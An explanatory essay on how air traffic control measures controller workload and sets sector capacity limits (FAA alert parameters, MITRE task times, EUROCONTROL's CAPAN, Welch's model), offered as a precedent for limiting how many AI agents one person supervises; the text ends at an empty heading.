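# Air traffic controller workload limits and sector capacity as a precedent for supervising AI agents

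## How one air traffic controller handles many aircraft

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving in an orderly stream. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs it in the United States, where more than 14,000 controllers handle about 45,000 flights a day, according to *How Air Traffic Works*, an episode of the agency's podcast. The FAA divides the airspace into sectors, each the responsibility of one controller or a small team. It divides the work at an airport into positions, which are jobs with their own duties and usually their own radio frequency. *How Air Traffic Control Works*, a short explainer from NASA's airspace laboratory, gives a typical load of 5 to 15 aircraft for a controller working the airspace around a busy airport.

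People who use AI agents now work in a partly similar way. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with limited human input. For example, it might edit a program, run the tests and submit the change for approval. An agent supervisor is the person who assigns, watches, corrects and approves that work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend* describes software engineers who start several agents at once on separate tasks. Superset, a software company, set a goal in *managing coding agents in parallel* for its staff to go from seven agents each to 100 by the end of 2026, and named human review as the obstacle. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, relays a programmer's remark that running four agents in parallel leaves a person worn out by 11 in the morning, and advises readers to find their own limit. Aviation authorities limit how much one controller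 supervises instead of leaving each controller to decide. What can people who direct many agents learn from those limits?

### One flight from gate to gate

In the FAA episode, Jennifer Ross, an air traffic manager at the agency's national command centre, follows a flight from Washington to San Francisco. While the aircraft is still at the gate, the crew gets a clearance, which is a controller's authorisation to proceed under stated conditions. According to the FAA's *ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, it normally gives the destination, departure procedure, route and altitude. The pilot reads it back, and the clearance delivery controller listens for mistakes. If low cloud has cut the number of landings San Francisco can accept, the flight may also get a fixed departure time. This is an example of flow management, which means delaying, rerouting or limiting flights to keep demand within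 capacity.

The ground controller directs aircraft along the taxiways. The local controller, who works in the same tower cab, is in charge of the runway and clears aircraft for takeoff. The two have to coordinate, for instance when a taxiing aircraft needs to cross a runway in use. They work mainly with their eyes and a radio, according to the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of human factors in air traffic control. At night or in fog, with similar-looking aircraft and various vehicles moving around, keeping track of where each one is takes effort. In a small tower, or at a quiet hour, one person may do both jobs.

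About five miles out, the local controller passes the flight to a departure controller at the TRACON (terminal radar approach control), who works from a radar screen. According to Ross, a TRACON's airspace extends 20 to 40 miles from the airport and up to between 15,000 and 23,000 feet. The departure controller turns and climbs the aircraft towards its route, then passes it to Washington Center, one of 21 en route centres that handle traffic in cruise. The flight crosses the country through one sector after another and starts to descend somewhere past Colorado. An approach controller at the Northern California TRACON fits it into the line of arrivals, the local controller at San Francisco clears it to land, and a ground controller directs it to the gate. NASA estimates that a crew flying the same trip in the other direction may talk to more than twenty controllers.

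### What the controller sees

Tower controllers can look out of the window, but the controllers who handle a flight between towers depend mainly on radar. Primary radar picks up echoes from anything in the air. Secondary radar gets a reply from the transponder, a device on board that sends a four-digit code and, on aircraft with the right equipment, the altitude. The FAA's computers give each flight its own code, match the reply to the flight plan and label the moving symbol on the screen with a data block, which shows the call sign, the assigned and actual altitudes, and the speed. With few exceptions, a controller must establish which symbol is which aircraft before giving radar service. Under the FAA's *Radar Identification*, one way to identify a departing aircraft is to see the new target within a mile of the runway's end.

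Chris Keyes, a controller at Washington Center, told the FAA podcast that controllers turn the map and labels on a flat screen into a three-dimensional mental picture, with a plan for the next 60 seconds, five minutes and ten minutes. This is usually called situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. To help maintain the picture, controllers record their instructions on flight strips, one for each aircraft. The strips were traditionally paper and are now often electronic. The National Research Council describes controllers who set a paper strip at an odd angle to remind themselves that the aircraft would need attention later.

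### What passes at a handoff

A handoff moves an aircraft from one controller to the next in stages. The sending controller makes the aircraft's data block flash on the receiving controller's screen. The receiving controller checks that the data block matches the radar target, then accepts the handoff with a click or a keystroke, which also approves the aircraft's entry. Next, the sending controller gives the crew the new radio frequency, and the crew calls in. Under the FAA's *General Control*, the receiving controller normally takes control only when the aircraft crosses the boundary. For a short time before that, the receiving controller is talking to an aircraft that is still in the sending controller's airspace, and needs the sending controller's agreement to turn it.

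The label carries most of the information. The sending controller must separately pass on anything it does not show, such as an assigned heading, a speed restriction or a drift from the cleared route. The FAA's *Transfer of Radar Identification* also requires the sending controller to resolve any potential conflict with other aircraft in their own area before the crew changes frequency, and to ask before changing the aircraft's path once the handoff has begun.

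The receiving controller can set conditions before accepting an aircraft. According to the National Research Council, the controller accepts once the sector is ready to absorb the extra traffic. Keyes describes the extreme case, in which a controller who has run out of ways to make room tells the feeding sector to stop and hold its aircraft until the jam clears. Controllers therefore have some say, minute by minute, in how much traffic they receive.

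Controllers use a simpler procedure, called a point out, for an aircraft that will cross only a small part of a neighbour's airspace. The neighbouring controller identifies the aircraft and approves its passage, but the crew stays on the original frequency.

### Keeping aircraft apart

A controller's first duty is to keep aircraft separated by a minimum vertical or horizontal distance. The FAA's *Radar Separation* requires two airliners cruising at 35,000 feet under an en route centre to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. If the controller puts one of them 1,000 feet higher, it may pass directly over the other. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each would close the 5-mile gap in about 19 seconds.

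The minimum separation usually drops to 3 miles near airports, where aircraft fly more slowly and the closer radar locates them more precisely. A small aircraft landing behind a heavy jet needs about 6 miles because of the turbulence in the jet's wake. If a controller allowed less than the required separation, the FAA used to call it an operational error, even if the aircraft were never going to collide. The air traffic service can therefore count failures that fall well short of a collision.

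Conflict alert software checks for the same thing by projecting each aircraft's track forward. When two aircraft are going to pass too close, or already have, their data blocks blink and an alarm sounds. The controller then has to judge the danger and warn the crew. Under FAA rules, a controller who sees that another controller's aircraft is in danger must tell that controller and not assume they have already noticed.

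### Who flies and who controls

The controller assigns a heading, an altitude or a speed, and the crew flies the aircraft, watches the weather ahead and deals with whatever goes wrong on board.

Crews must comply promptly with the controller's instructions, but in US law the pilot in command has final authority on operating the aircraft. A pilot who thinks a clearance would break a rule or endanger the aircraft has to ask for a different one, and in an emergency may deviate first and report afterwards. Crews also have the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, on-board equipment that warns of nearby aircraft and advises how to avoid them. A crew that leaves its clearance to follow that advice tells the controller as soon as possible. The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* describes the overlap in duties as intentional, so that pilots and controllers can often make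 up for each other's failures. Every aircraft a controller handles carries trained people who are also trying to avoid a collision, a safeguard with no obvious counterpart in a fleet of AI agents.

The FAA tells pilots to write or telephone the facility later if they want to know the reason for an instruction, because controllers cannot spare the time or the radio channel to explain. Keyes regards the work as communicating first and keeping aircraft apart second, since a good plan is useless if the controller has no gap on the frequency to pass it on.

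Much of the traffic needs little attention from the controller. Aircraft follow published routes, which Keyes likens to tunnels in the sky, and when one is crossing the sector in level flight, the controller may only have to answer its first call and mention any nearby traffic. Conflicts and exceptions take more work. A crew may ask to climb out of turbulence when another aircraft is in the way, or a pilot may fail to slow down as instructed. Thunderstorms may push a southbound stream of traffic east into the next sector, whose controller then has to move other aircraft east as well. Pilots flying under visual flight rules are responsible for seeing and avoiding others, and they can enter the same airspace without contacting the controller. The remedies are fairly simple. The controller can change an aircraft's altitude or speed, turn it off course and back again to delay it, or, as one of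 the last resorts, have it circle in an oval holding pattern.

This description fits cruising traffic better than arrivals. Aircraft near an airport are constantly climbing, descending and merging, and NASA notes that keeping them apart can take frequent instructions on speed, heading and altitude. An approach controller's job is therefore closer to directing each aircraft than to stepping in only for exceptions.

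The FAA also decides in advance what a controller should drop when there is too much to do. Separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts come first. Controllers must provide additional services only when the situation permits, and the FAA lists heavy traffic, a crowded frequency and the controller's workload among the factors that may prevent this.

### The people around the screen

One or two controllers usually work an en route sector. The radar controller talks to the aircraft and keeps them separated. The data controller, whom the FAA calls the radar associate, plans ahead, coordinates with other sectors by landline and keeps the flight data up to date. These roles overlap. Under the FAA's *Team Position Responsibilities*, the whole team is responsible for the sector, and both controllers must ensure separation. The tasks are the same whether one, two or three people work the sector,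 so a controller working alone does all of them.

The operations supervisor oversees a tower, a radar room or an area of a centre, and normally has no aircraft to control. An agent supervisor's job, despite the name, is more like the controller's. Under the FAA's *Watch Supervision-Terminal/En Route*, the operations supervisor monitors traffic volume, assigns people to positions, arranges their relief and corrects mistakes on the spot. If no supervisor is available, a qualified controller takes over as controller-in-charge, and anyone working a shift alone also supervises. The FAA tightened these rules in August 2025, when *Watch Supervision Assignments* required facilities to staff the role, as far as possible, with someone who has no other operational duties, and to report the periods when they could not. The requirement does not generally cover the midnight shift.

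As traffic builds, the supervisor can split the airspace among more controllers, then combine sectors again when traffic falls. Formal limits guide those choices. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, advises that a unit should not handle more aircraft than it safely can. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, quotes this advice in its *VFR Traffic Workload and capacity Study* (2024). In the United States, each sector has a figure called FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, which triggers a review when predicted traffic exceeds it. Both limits depend on an estimate of how much effort a given amount of traffic will require from the controller.

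## What controller workload is and how it is measured

A controller might have eight aircraft in the sector, all in level cruise and well apart. Each crew calls in, the controller answers and perhaps mentions nearby traffic, and a few minutes later the controller hands the aircraft on. If the eight aircraft are instead climbing and descending through each other's altitudes, the controller may have to check many of the 28 possible pairs more than once, stop some aircraft at intermediate altitudes and remember to let them continue later.

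The two situations differ in complexity, the features of traffic and airspace that make the same number of aircraft easier or harder to handle, and in taskload, the demands that traffic places on the controller. An observer can count taskload, for instance as calls to answer and altitude changes to issue. Workload is the effort a particular controller needs to meet those demands at a particular time. Two controllers with the same taskload can have different workloads, because a veteran of the sector may find the climbing and descending traffic routine while a newly qualified controller struggles with it.

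Ibáñez-Gijón, Travieso and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of COMETA model of mental workload in air traffic control*, treat workload as something researchers can only infer, by asking the controller, watching how the work goes, or looking for effects on the body. They also concede that taskload and workload are hard to separate, because it is hard to say how demanding a task is without saying for whom. Many studies are less strict about the distinction and use ratings of "complexity" as a stand-in for workload.

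### Counts, timings and radio calls

The simplest measure is the number of aircraft. A service can forecast it from flight plans, and everyone in the control room understands it. The US Monitor Alert Parameter is a threshold on this number.

A count of aircraft is a poor measure of workload when the mix of traffic changes. *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (Henderson, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from London Middle Sector, which lies above the airspace of London's airports. At about 10:40 one day, the controller was talking to four aircraft and issued five clearances over the next ten minutes. Just after noon, the controller was talking to seven, with two more about to enter, and issued 26. The number of aircraft had roughly doubled, while the number of clearances had risen fivefold. Superset's target of 100 agents per person has the same problem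 because it is also just a count.

Another approach, which some services use to set sector limits, is to time each routine task and add up the seconds. This works for tasks an observer can see, but it can't measure the time controllers spend planning and watching.

Radio use is easier to record. Djokic (2014), in *Investigation into Air Traffic Complexity as a Driver of a Controller's Workload*, analysed simulations run in Budapest by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Controllers' activity, including radio time and data entries, helped predict how they rated their own workload, even after Djokic accounted for traffic complexity.

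Call counts are a flawed measure of workload because calls vary so much in difficulty. In rough weather almost every crew may ask how bumpy the air is ahead, and each request counts as much as a turn that prevents a conflict. A controller can also solve a hard problem with only a few instructions. Henderson and colleagues point out that three or four clearances in ten minutes might be routine or might be the result of intricate planning. They trust a high count more, since 15 clearances in ten minutes are unlikely to be easy work.

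### Asking the controller

In the Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), controllers rate their workload with a single number every few minutes as they work. The Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT) is similar, using a keypad that prompts for a rating at set intervals. Controllers fill in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) afterwards. Its six scales cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Despite its name, it measures workload in the sense used here, not taskload.

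Ratings come closest to a direct report of effort, and researchers often judge other measures by how well they agree with ratings. But ratings have well-known faults. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* (Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues, 2025) lists gaps between ratings, faulty recall and large differences between raters. Two controllers who both answer "5" may not mean the same thing. Asking for a rating also adds a task when a controller may already have too many. In live operations, controllers know when a service is collecting ratings, so they may adjust their answers if they think the ratings will affect staffing or their reputation.

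Mistakes are a late sign of rising workload. As traffic gets more difficult, controllers try harder and change their working methods, so their performance can look fine while their effort increases.

### Signals from the eyes and the brain

Physiological measures could track workload continuously without interrupting the controller. Navia and colleagues tested eye measures on 24 students with no experience of air traffic control. Each student worked six 16-minute simulations, with either six or twelve aircraft and three levels of airspace complexity, and gave an ISA rating every two minutes. With twelve aircraft, the students blinked less and their pupils were wider, though the average difference in pupil width was only 0.03 mm (3.44 against 3.41 mm). The room had no windows and the lighting was constant. Pupils also react to brightness, so the difference would probably be much harder to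 detect in a tower cab.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *DMG-GCN*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) used it on 21 air traffic management students doing simulated tower tasks at three levels of difficulty. Their software identified the level correctly 80.3% of the time for people whose data was not used in training, compared with about a third for guessing. Classifying new people's data is difficult because brain signals differ a lot from person to person.

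However, the software learned to recognise which of three tasks a student was doing, and this is closer to taskload than to workload. In the easy task, call signs and routes appeared as text on the screen. In the medium task, the students had to remember them from a voice message. The hard task added possible conflicts and mental arithmetic. Some of the difference in the signals could come from reading text or doing sums, regardless of how much effort the task took.

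Optical brain imaging shines near-infrared light through the forehead to track oxygen in the blood near the surface of the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but blood flow takes several seconds to respond. None of these methods can yet measure workload dependably in the control room. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviewed 34 articles and concluded that current monitoring does not reliably distinguish an overloaded controller from one with too little to do.

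### Dynamic density

Composite scores start from the aircraft count and add the features that make traffic difficult. The best known is dynamic density, which is a weighted sum:

D = w₀N + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here N is the number of aircraft, each x measures one feature of the traffic, and each w is the weight on that feature. Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues developed an early version at NASA, described in *Dynamic Density* (1998). They interviewed controllers and chose eight features that a computer could calculate from radar tracks in real time. Three were the numbers of aircraft that had changed heading, speed or altitude in the past two minutes. The others counted aircraft that were close to another aircraft, and those that software predicted would come into conflict.

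The team fitted the weights to data from Denver's en route centre and dropped two features that added almost nothing. Each aircraft in the sector added 0.79 to the score. A change of altitude added 0.88, a change of heading added 2.17, and involvement in a predicted conflict with an aircraft 25 to 70 miles away added 1.85. With these weights, eight well-separated aircraft in level cruise score about 6. If all eight change altitude within two minutes and four of them are in such predicted conflicts, the score is about 21.

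To test the idea, observers sat behind Denver controllers for 24.5 hours and logged their radio calls and screen actions. The researchers also asked 65 controllers at Oakland to set the weights by judgement. The fitted weights predicted activity best (a correlation of 0.71), followed by equal weights for every feature (0.67) and the Oakland controllers' weights (0.65). The Oakland controllers put the most weight on predicted conflicts within 25 miles. The fitted formula left these out, probably because they were too rare in the Denver data to show an effect.

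Observed activity still doesn't measure effort. In a later paper also titled *Dynamic Density*, Kopardekar and Magyarits had 72 controllers and supervisors at four US centres watch replays of traffic from 36 sectors and rate its complexity every two minutes, which produced more than 6,400 ratings. A formula that pooled features from several research groups predicted these ratings better than the aircraft count did at every centre, but it performed worst at Cleveland.

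For *Airspace Complexity Measurement* (2009), Kopardekar, Schwartz and colleagues therefore returned to Cleveland. This time six controllers and a supervisor handled simulated traffic themselves in nine 75-minute runs, and the controllers entered a rating from 1 to 7 every five minutes. The table shows the share of variation each measure accounted for.

| Traffic | What the measure had to predict | Aircraft count alone | Dynamic density |
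|---|---|---|---|
| Denver, live (equal weights) | Observed activity | 33% | 55% |
| Four centres, replayed | Complexity ratings | 23% | 39% |
| Cleveland only, replayed | Complexity ratings | 13% | 32% |
| Cleveland, simulated | Complexity ratings | 46% | 69% |

Dynamic density does better in every comparison, by a useful margin. The 69% is probably too high, though, because the researchers narrowed 52 candidate features to 17 and then judged the formula on the same 693 ratings they had used to fit it. Some of the weights are also hard to interpret. For example, the number of climbing aircraft has a negative weight, so more climbing aircraft lower the predicted rating if everything else is equal. This can happen when features overlap, so the weights are not a reliable measure of how much workload each feature adds.

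The formula's errors also generally grew as the ratings rose, which the researchers suggest was because they had few high ratings to learn from. This is a bigger problem for anyone setting a limit, because the score was least accurate in the heavy traffic where a service would most need it.

The weights may also not be valid in other airspace. *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) applied US weights to airspace around Brest in France, but only to compare one schedule with another. Even a formula with local weights can mostly track the aircraft count. Britain's en route centres use a weighted sum with weights for each sector and extra points for known trouble spots. Henderson and colleagues found that this sum had a correlation of 0.94 with the aircraft count, but only 0.76 with the number of clearances controllers later issued.

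### A forecast from live data

Henderson, De Ath and Pepper (2026), in *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions*, instead counted the pairs of aircraft in London Middle Sector that a controller would need to watch or separate. Two licensed controllers helped them tune software to pick out these pairs. On 50 new traffic snapshots, the software found 84% of the aircraft that the controllers considered relevant, and the controllers agreed with 84% of its selections. The controllers judged relevance by correcting the software's selections, which may have biased them towards agreeing with it.

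The forecast uses live estimates of when each aircraft will reach points on its route, allowing for early and late arrivals. It then calculates how likely each aircraft is to be on each stretch of route at a given time. For every two stretches, it multiplies the chance that both have an aircraft on them by how often aircraft in those positions needed attention in 2024. The sum of these products is the expected number of aircraft pairs needing attention.

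The team tested the method on one day in May 2025, with a forecast every minute from 06:00 to 16:00. Forecasts made 45 minutes ahead, which gives a supervisor time to rearrange staff, had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the number of pairs the software later found, compared with 0.55 for a forecast of the aircraft count. The software therefore forecast taskload better than a simple count did, though the evidence comes from only one sector on one day. The study does not establish whether the software can forecast workload, because the researchers did not ask the controllers on duty how hard they were working.

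### When two measures disagree

The choice of workload measure can affect which controllers get help, because the measures do not always rise and fall together. Lee and Prevot's *Prediction of Traffic Complexity and Controller Workload in Mixed Equipage NextGen Environments* describes a simulation in which controllers worked four high-altitude sectors around Kansas City. The researchers varied the share of aircraft with datalink, which replaces some radio calls with text messages. When 10% of aircraft had datalink, controllers handled 16 aircraft on average and rated their workload at 4.0 out of 6. When 90% had it, they handled more aircraft, 18 on average, but rated their workload lower, at 2.6.

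The simulation's design somewhat exaggerates the conflict between aircraft count and workload, because supervisors rerouted traffic using a score that treated an aircraft without datalink as about a third more work. They therefore kept numbers down in the runs where each aircraft took more effort. Even so, controllers found the runs with 18 aircraft easier than those with 16.

The measures also disagreed in the eye-tracking experiment, where more complex airspace raised the students' ratings but did not change their pupil size. Zhang and colleagues argue that workload is not a single quantity, because remembering call signs and predicting conflicts draw on different mental processes. Djokic found that different components of complexity drove workload in different sectors. This evidence suggests that "workload" covers several related things, and that no single instrument is likely to capture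 them all.

Which workload measure a service should trust depends on the decision. Controllers can't rate traffic an hour before it arrives, so planners working that far ahead have to use a count or a complexity score. They should check it against controllers' ratings in each sector, and again whenever equipment or procedures change. Lee and Prevot suggest keeping the result in units of aircraft, so supervisors can read an adjusted count the way they already read the ordinary one.

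A controller who reports being close to their limit while working should get relief, even if the traffic count is well within the traffic limit. But a low workload rating does not justify sending a controller more traffic than that limit allows, because ratings differ too much between people.

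## How the capacity of a sector is calculated

Separation rules would let far more aircraft into most sectors than a controller could handle. *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, by Welch, Andrews and colleagues, reports that high-altitude sectors around the north-eastern United States held one aircraft per 2,700 cubic nautical miles at the busiest moment in its data. Keeping aircraft 7 miles apart horizontally and 0.2 miles vertically would leave room for one per 30 cubic nautical miles or so.

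A controller runs out of time long before the airspace is full, so planners base a sector's capacity on the controller's time. They estimate how many seconds of work each flight requires, decide how much of the controller's time that work may fill, and calculate how many flights fit. The FAA's *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity*, a slide presentation for a 2025 workshop, states that there is no universal rule for this calculation. Countries differ on both the seconds of work per flight and the share of the controller's time that work may fill.

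### The 36-second rule

From 1995 to 2018, the FAA calculated each sector's Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP) by assuming that every aircraft needs 36 seconds of a controller's time. The agency's slides derive the number from a judgement that a sector works best with no more than 25 aircraft in any 15 minutes, since 900 seconds divided by 25 is 36. Vern Payne, who answered questions for the FAA at a workshop hosted by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, said instead that the number came from observers who sat behind controllers with stopwatches. His answer is in *Airspace Capacity* (2025), ICAO's written record of the questions and answers. Both accounts may be true, but neither includes how much the time varied from one flight or sector to another.

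At 36 seconds each, a controller can take on a new aircraft every 0.6 minutes. If aircraft stay in the sector for 9 minutes, everything that entered in the past 9 minutes is still there. The number present at one time is therefore:

MAP = average minutes in the sector ÷ 0.6

An average flight time of 9 minutes through a sector gave a monitor alert parameter (MAP) of 15 aircraft. An average of 12 minutes would have given 20, but the FAA set a ceiling of 18, so the sector's MAP was 18. Facilities calculated the average from flights between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., Monday to Friday, in a single week. They could then raise or lower the result by up to three aircraft, or by more after a further process.

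Below the ceiling, the rule allows one aircraft every 36 seconds, or 100 an hour, which takes up all 3,600 seconds of the controller's time. *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction* (Welch, Cho and colleagues, 2013) interprets the rule as assuming that handoffs are the controller's only work and can fill all of the available time. The ceiling reduced the workload allowed in large sectors. For example, eighteen aircraft that each stay 20 minutes amount to 54 flights an hour, or about 32 minutes of work. Only about 10% of en route sectors ever reached the limit.

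The main criticism was that 36 seconds cannot be right for every sector. Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*, note that the rule would set the limit too high where two streams of traffic merge, and too low where every aircraft is level and going the same way. They compared the rule's results with the limits published by Miami's en route centre. The rule gave 18 for one sector where the centre used 10, and 10.6 for another where the centre used 15. The researchers did not know the centre's reasons, but they think its staff had corrected the rule from experience.

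The calculation was also unstable. Over seven weeks of one autumn, the choice of week changed a Miami sector's result by 1.9 aircraft on average, and by as much as 4.6. The order did not specify whether to include flights that only briefly crossed a corner of the sector, and leaving out those that stayed less than a minute raised the result by 1.0 on average. The formula therefore needed local judgement to be usable.

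One weakness of local judgement was that alert figures hardly varied with sector size in the north-east, where Welch and colleagues found that 15 and 16 were the most common values for both large and small sectors. Sixteen aircraft in a sector of 1,000 cubic nautical miles would be packed more than ten times as densely as in an average sector there.

### The task model that replaced it

In November 2018, the FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* replaced the formula with a workload model that the agency had developed with the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. The FAA said it made the change because the old method did not reflect the complexity of each sector's traffic, did not allow for changes over time, and gave no figures for sectors that controllers often worked in combination.

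MITRE had begun the model in the early 2000s to study sector capacity, according to the National Academies, and the FAA first used it to plan staffing. The software goes through records of real traffic and looks for events that would require the radar controller to act. Each event adds a set number of seconds. The Transportation Research Board's *Task Load Model* (2010) lists the times then in use, including these:

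| Task | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Accept an aircraft entering the sector | 17.4 |
| Hand off an aircraft leaving it | 14.0 |
| Clear an aircraft to climb or descend | 14.6 |
| Keep two aircraft apart | 27.6 |
| Handle an arrival at an airport without full radar service | 52.3 |
| Reroute an aircraft | 60.0 |

An aircraft that crosses the sector in level flight takes 31.4 seconds of the controller's time plus some time for monitoring, which is close to the old figure of 36 seconds. If it also climbs and the controller has to turn it away from another aircraft, the total is 73.6 seconds. The software spreads these times over the minutes in which the controller would probably do the work, then adds them up for every 15-minute period.

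The FAA now sets the limit at 90% of the time available, or 810 seconds out of 900. To convert this into a number of aircraft, it sorts a sector's past traffic by whether aircraft were mainly cruising, changing altitude or being delayed, and by how much separation work they caused. It gives each kind of traffic an alert value based on the highest counts observed, then averages the values, weighted by how often each kind occurs. In the FAA's worked example, easy cruising traffic has a value of 22 and occurs 32% of the time. Climbing and descending traffic that needs little separation work has a value of 19 and occurs 41% of the time. With six rarer kinds included, the weighted average is 20.

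A single average is easy to use but too high for the hardest traffic. In the same example, the value for delayed traffic with a lot of separation work is 17. Such traffic occurs about 2% of the time, and the alert then comes three aircraft late unless someone lowers the MAP.

A National Academies committee reviewed the model in 2010, while the FAA was using it for staffing. The Transportation Research Board's *Air Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain* describes the model as better than its predecessors because it took complexity into account, but in need of more supporting data. The committee criticized the task times most sharply, concluding that there was no way to know whether they were valid. MITRE had produced most of them with a technique that breaks a task into keystrokes, glances and spoken syllables and adds up standard times for each. Designers normally use this technique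 for equipment that cannot yet be observed in use, but MITRE could have timed real controllers. The technique allowed 150 milliseconds for a spoken syllable, but controllers in an FAA simulation took 187.

It also questioned whether the times could simply be added together. Controllers do some tasks at the same time, so the total would be too high. They may also work faster when they are busy, in which case a task has no fixed duration.

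MITRE later did some of what the committee wanted. *Workload-Based Capacity for Air Traffic Management* describes a field and laboratory evaluation that MITRE used to check which tasks the model covered and to calibrate the model's values. The FAA's 2025 slides also list field observation and simulations with controllers as sources for the task times.

### A trigger for review

The MAP is a trigger for review, not a legal ceiling on traffic. The FAA's order requires facilities to check predicted traffic at least an hour ahead, and preferably 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead. After an alert, traffic management staff assess the likely effect and recommend a response, which may be to accept the extra aircraft for a short time.

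The order also lets staff lower the figure for thunderstorms, turbulence or a failed navigation aid, and raise it when conditions make the work easier. Payne distinguishes declared capacity, which the FAA sets for normal conditions, from the operational capacity on a particular day. The declared figure is based on a controller of average experience, and supervisors allow for the people they have on shift.

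Traffic managers told Hanson and colleagues that they often lowered their own threshold in bad weather but left the old number in the software. The automatic alert would then be least reliable in the conditions that most reduce capacity.

### CAPAN and its 42 minutes

EUROCONTROL's method, CAPAN, also adds up task times, but it uses simulated flights. Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* gives the example of an airliner from Athens to Milan that crosses two sectors and descends from 38,000 to 34,000 feet. For each sector, the simulator records work on the flight's data, a search for conflicts, and a first and last radio call. The descent adds a clearance and a check of the aircraft's level. The tasks fall into five groups: flight data, conflict search, coordination, routine radio calls and radar work.

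The analysts run a typical day's traffic many times, varying when aircraft enter and how they perform. They fit a curve to the controller's recorded working time against the number of flights entering per hour. Capacity is the number of entries per hour at which working time on the curve reaches 42 minutes, or 70% of the hour. In CAPAN, anything above that counts as overload, and 32 to 41 minutes counts as heavy load. At least two working controllers from each unit help set the procedures and task times, so the results depend partly on their judgement.

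According to Russo, EUROCONTROL arrived at 70% during the first CAPAN studies, when it ran several real-time simulations and adjusted the software's rules alongside them. The other 30% covers time to recover and work the software cannot record as a separate event, such as generally watching the radar screen. The threshold is therefore valid only with CAPAN's own list of tasks. If a service added general monitoring to the list and kept the 70%, it would count the monitoring twice and set its limit too low. Russo gives no results from the early simulations, so it is unclear whether controllers' performance changed sharply at around 70% or declined gradually.

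### Do other services use 60% or 90%?

At the 2025 workshop, an anonymous participant asked how EUROCONTROL had chosen 70% when Brazil and Saudi Arabia use 60% and the FAA uses 90%. ICAO's record contains no written reply. The FAA figure is correct, but it measures something different from CAPAN's 70%. The FAA counts scanning the screen as a task, whereas CAPAN does not record it and leaves it to the remaining 30%. The gap between the two limits is therefore probably smaller than 20 percentage points, but finding out how much smaller would require running both methods on the same sector.

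The 60% is the top of a range that starts at 40%, for controllers working without radar or similar surveillance. Brazil and Saudi Arabia use the formula:

N = φT ÷ (ητ)

Here N is the number of aircraft one controller can handle at once, T is the average time an aircraft spends in the sector, η is the number of radio exchanges per aircraft, and τ is the length of each exchange. Both countries define φ as the share of the controller's time available for planning separation, but in the formula it acts as the share of time that radio exchanges may fill.

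In Brazil's worked example, each aircraft stays in the sector for 12 minutes and needs six exchanges of 9 seconds each. With φ at 60%, the capacity is eight aircraft. The old US rule gives 20 for the same 12 minutes, before its ceiling is applied. The whole difference arises because Brazil's method allows 54 seconds per aircraft instead of 36, and lets this work fill 60% of the controller's time instead of all of it.

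Payne told the workshop that the FAA had based its 90% threshold on statistical analysis and on how advanced its automation is. He said the FAA's software takes over much of the coordination and leaves controllers more time to separate aircraft. This is a better argument for shorter task times than for a higher threshold. If automation has already cut the seconds per flight, raising the threshold for the same reason may count the benefit twice.

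### Why conflict work grows faster than traffic

Doubling the number of aircraft roughly doubles the handoffs. It roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could come into conflict. Welch (2015), in *En Route Sector Capacity Model*, builds this into a formula for the share of time that controllers are busy. The version that Welch and colleagues first set out in full is, slightly simplified:

G = b + hN/T + rN/P + cBN²/Q

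The four terms are:

- b, background work that does not depend on traffic, such as checking the weather forecast
- handoff work, which takes h seconds for each aircraft and is spread over the time T that it stays in the sector
- recurring work such as monitoring, which takes r seconds per aircraft and comes round every P seconds
- conflict work, which takes c seconds per conflict. The number of conflicts rises with the square of N and falls as the sector's volume Q increases. B depends on the separation required and on how fast aircraft close on each other.

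In one example, aircraft take 20 minutes to cross a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles. The calculation allows 10% of the controllers' time for background work, 15 seconds for each handoff, 2 seconds per aircraft every five minutes for recurring work, and 50 seconds for each conflict. With eight aircraft, conflicts take up about 9% of the controllers' time and all work takes 34%. With sixteen, conflicts take 36% and all work takes 77%. A seventeenth aircraft would push the total past the limit of 80%.

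The 80% threshold comes from simulations that D. K. Schmidt ran in the 1970s, in which controllers reported that a sector was full once they were busy about 80% of the time. It is one of the few thresholds with a known link to controllers' own reports of their workload, but it is old and depends on how Schmidt defined and timed the tasks.

Welch's later work weakens the claim that conflicts are what limit a sector's capacity. Welch and colleagues could not measure task times directly in live traffic, so they looked for values that would explain the highest traffic counts on record. *Applications of a Macroscopic Model for En Route Sector Capacity*, by Welch, Andrews and colleagues, reports that the best estimate of the time per conflict fell from 104 seconds to 82 and then to 62 as they added better data. By 2015, using records from the ten busiest days of 2007 at each US centre, Welch found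 that recurring work took the most time in sectors of average size, and conflict work took the most time only in very small ones. Recurring work was 44% higher if every aircraft climbed or descended by more than 2,000 feet.

The 2015 model fitted the data about 15% better than the best version of the old flight-time rule. However, Welch had removed the 248 cases in which traffic exceeded the new model's capacity by more than four aircraft, on the grounds that they came from terminal and oceanic sectors, which work differently. Traffic managers were also already using the MAP to hold traffic down, so the highest counts in the traffic records partly reflect the old limit. Controllers could not necessarily handle those counts safely every day.

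### An invented example

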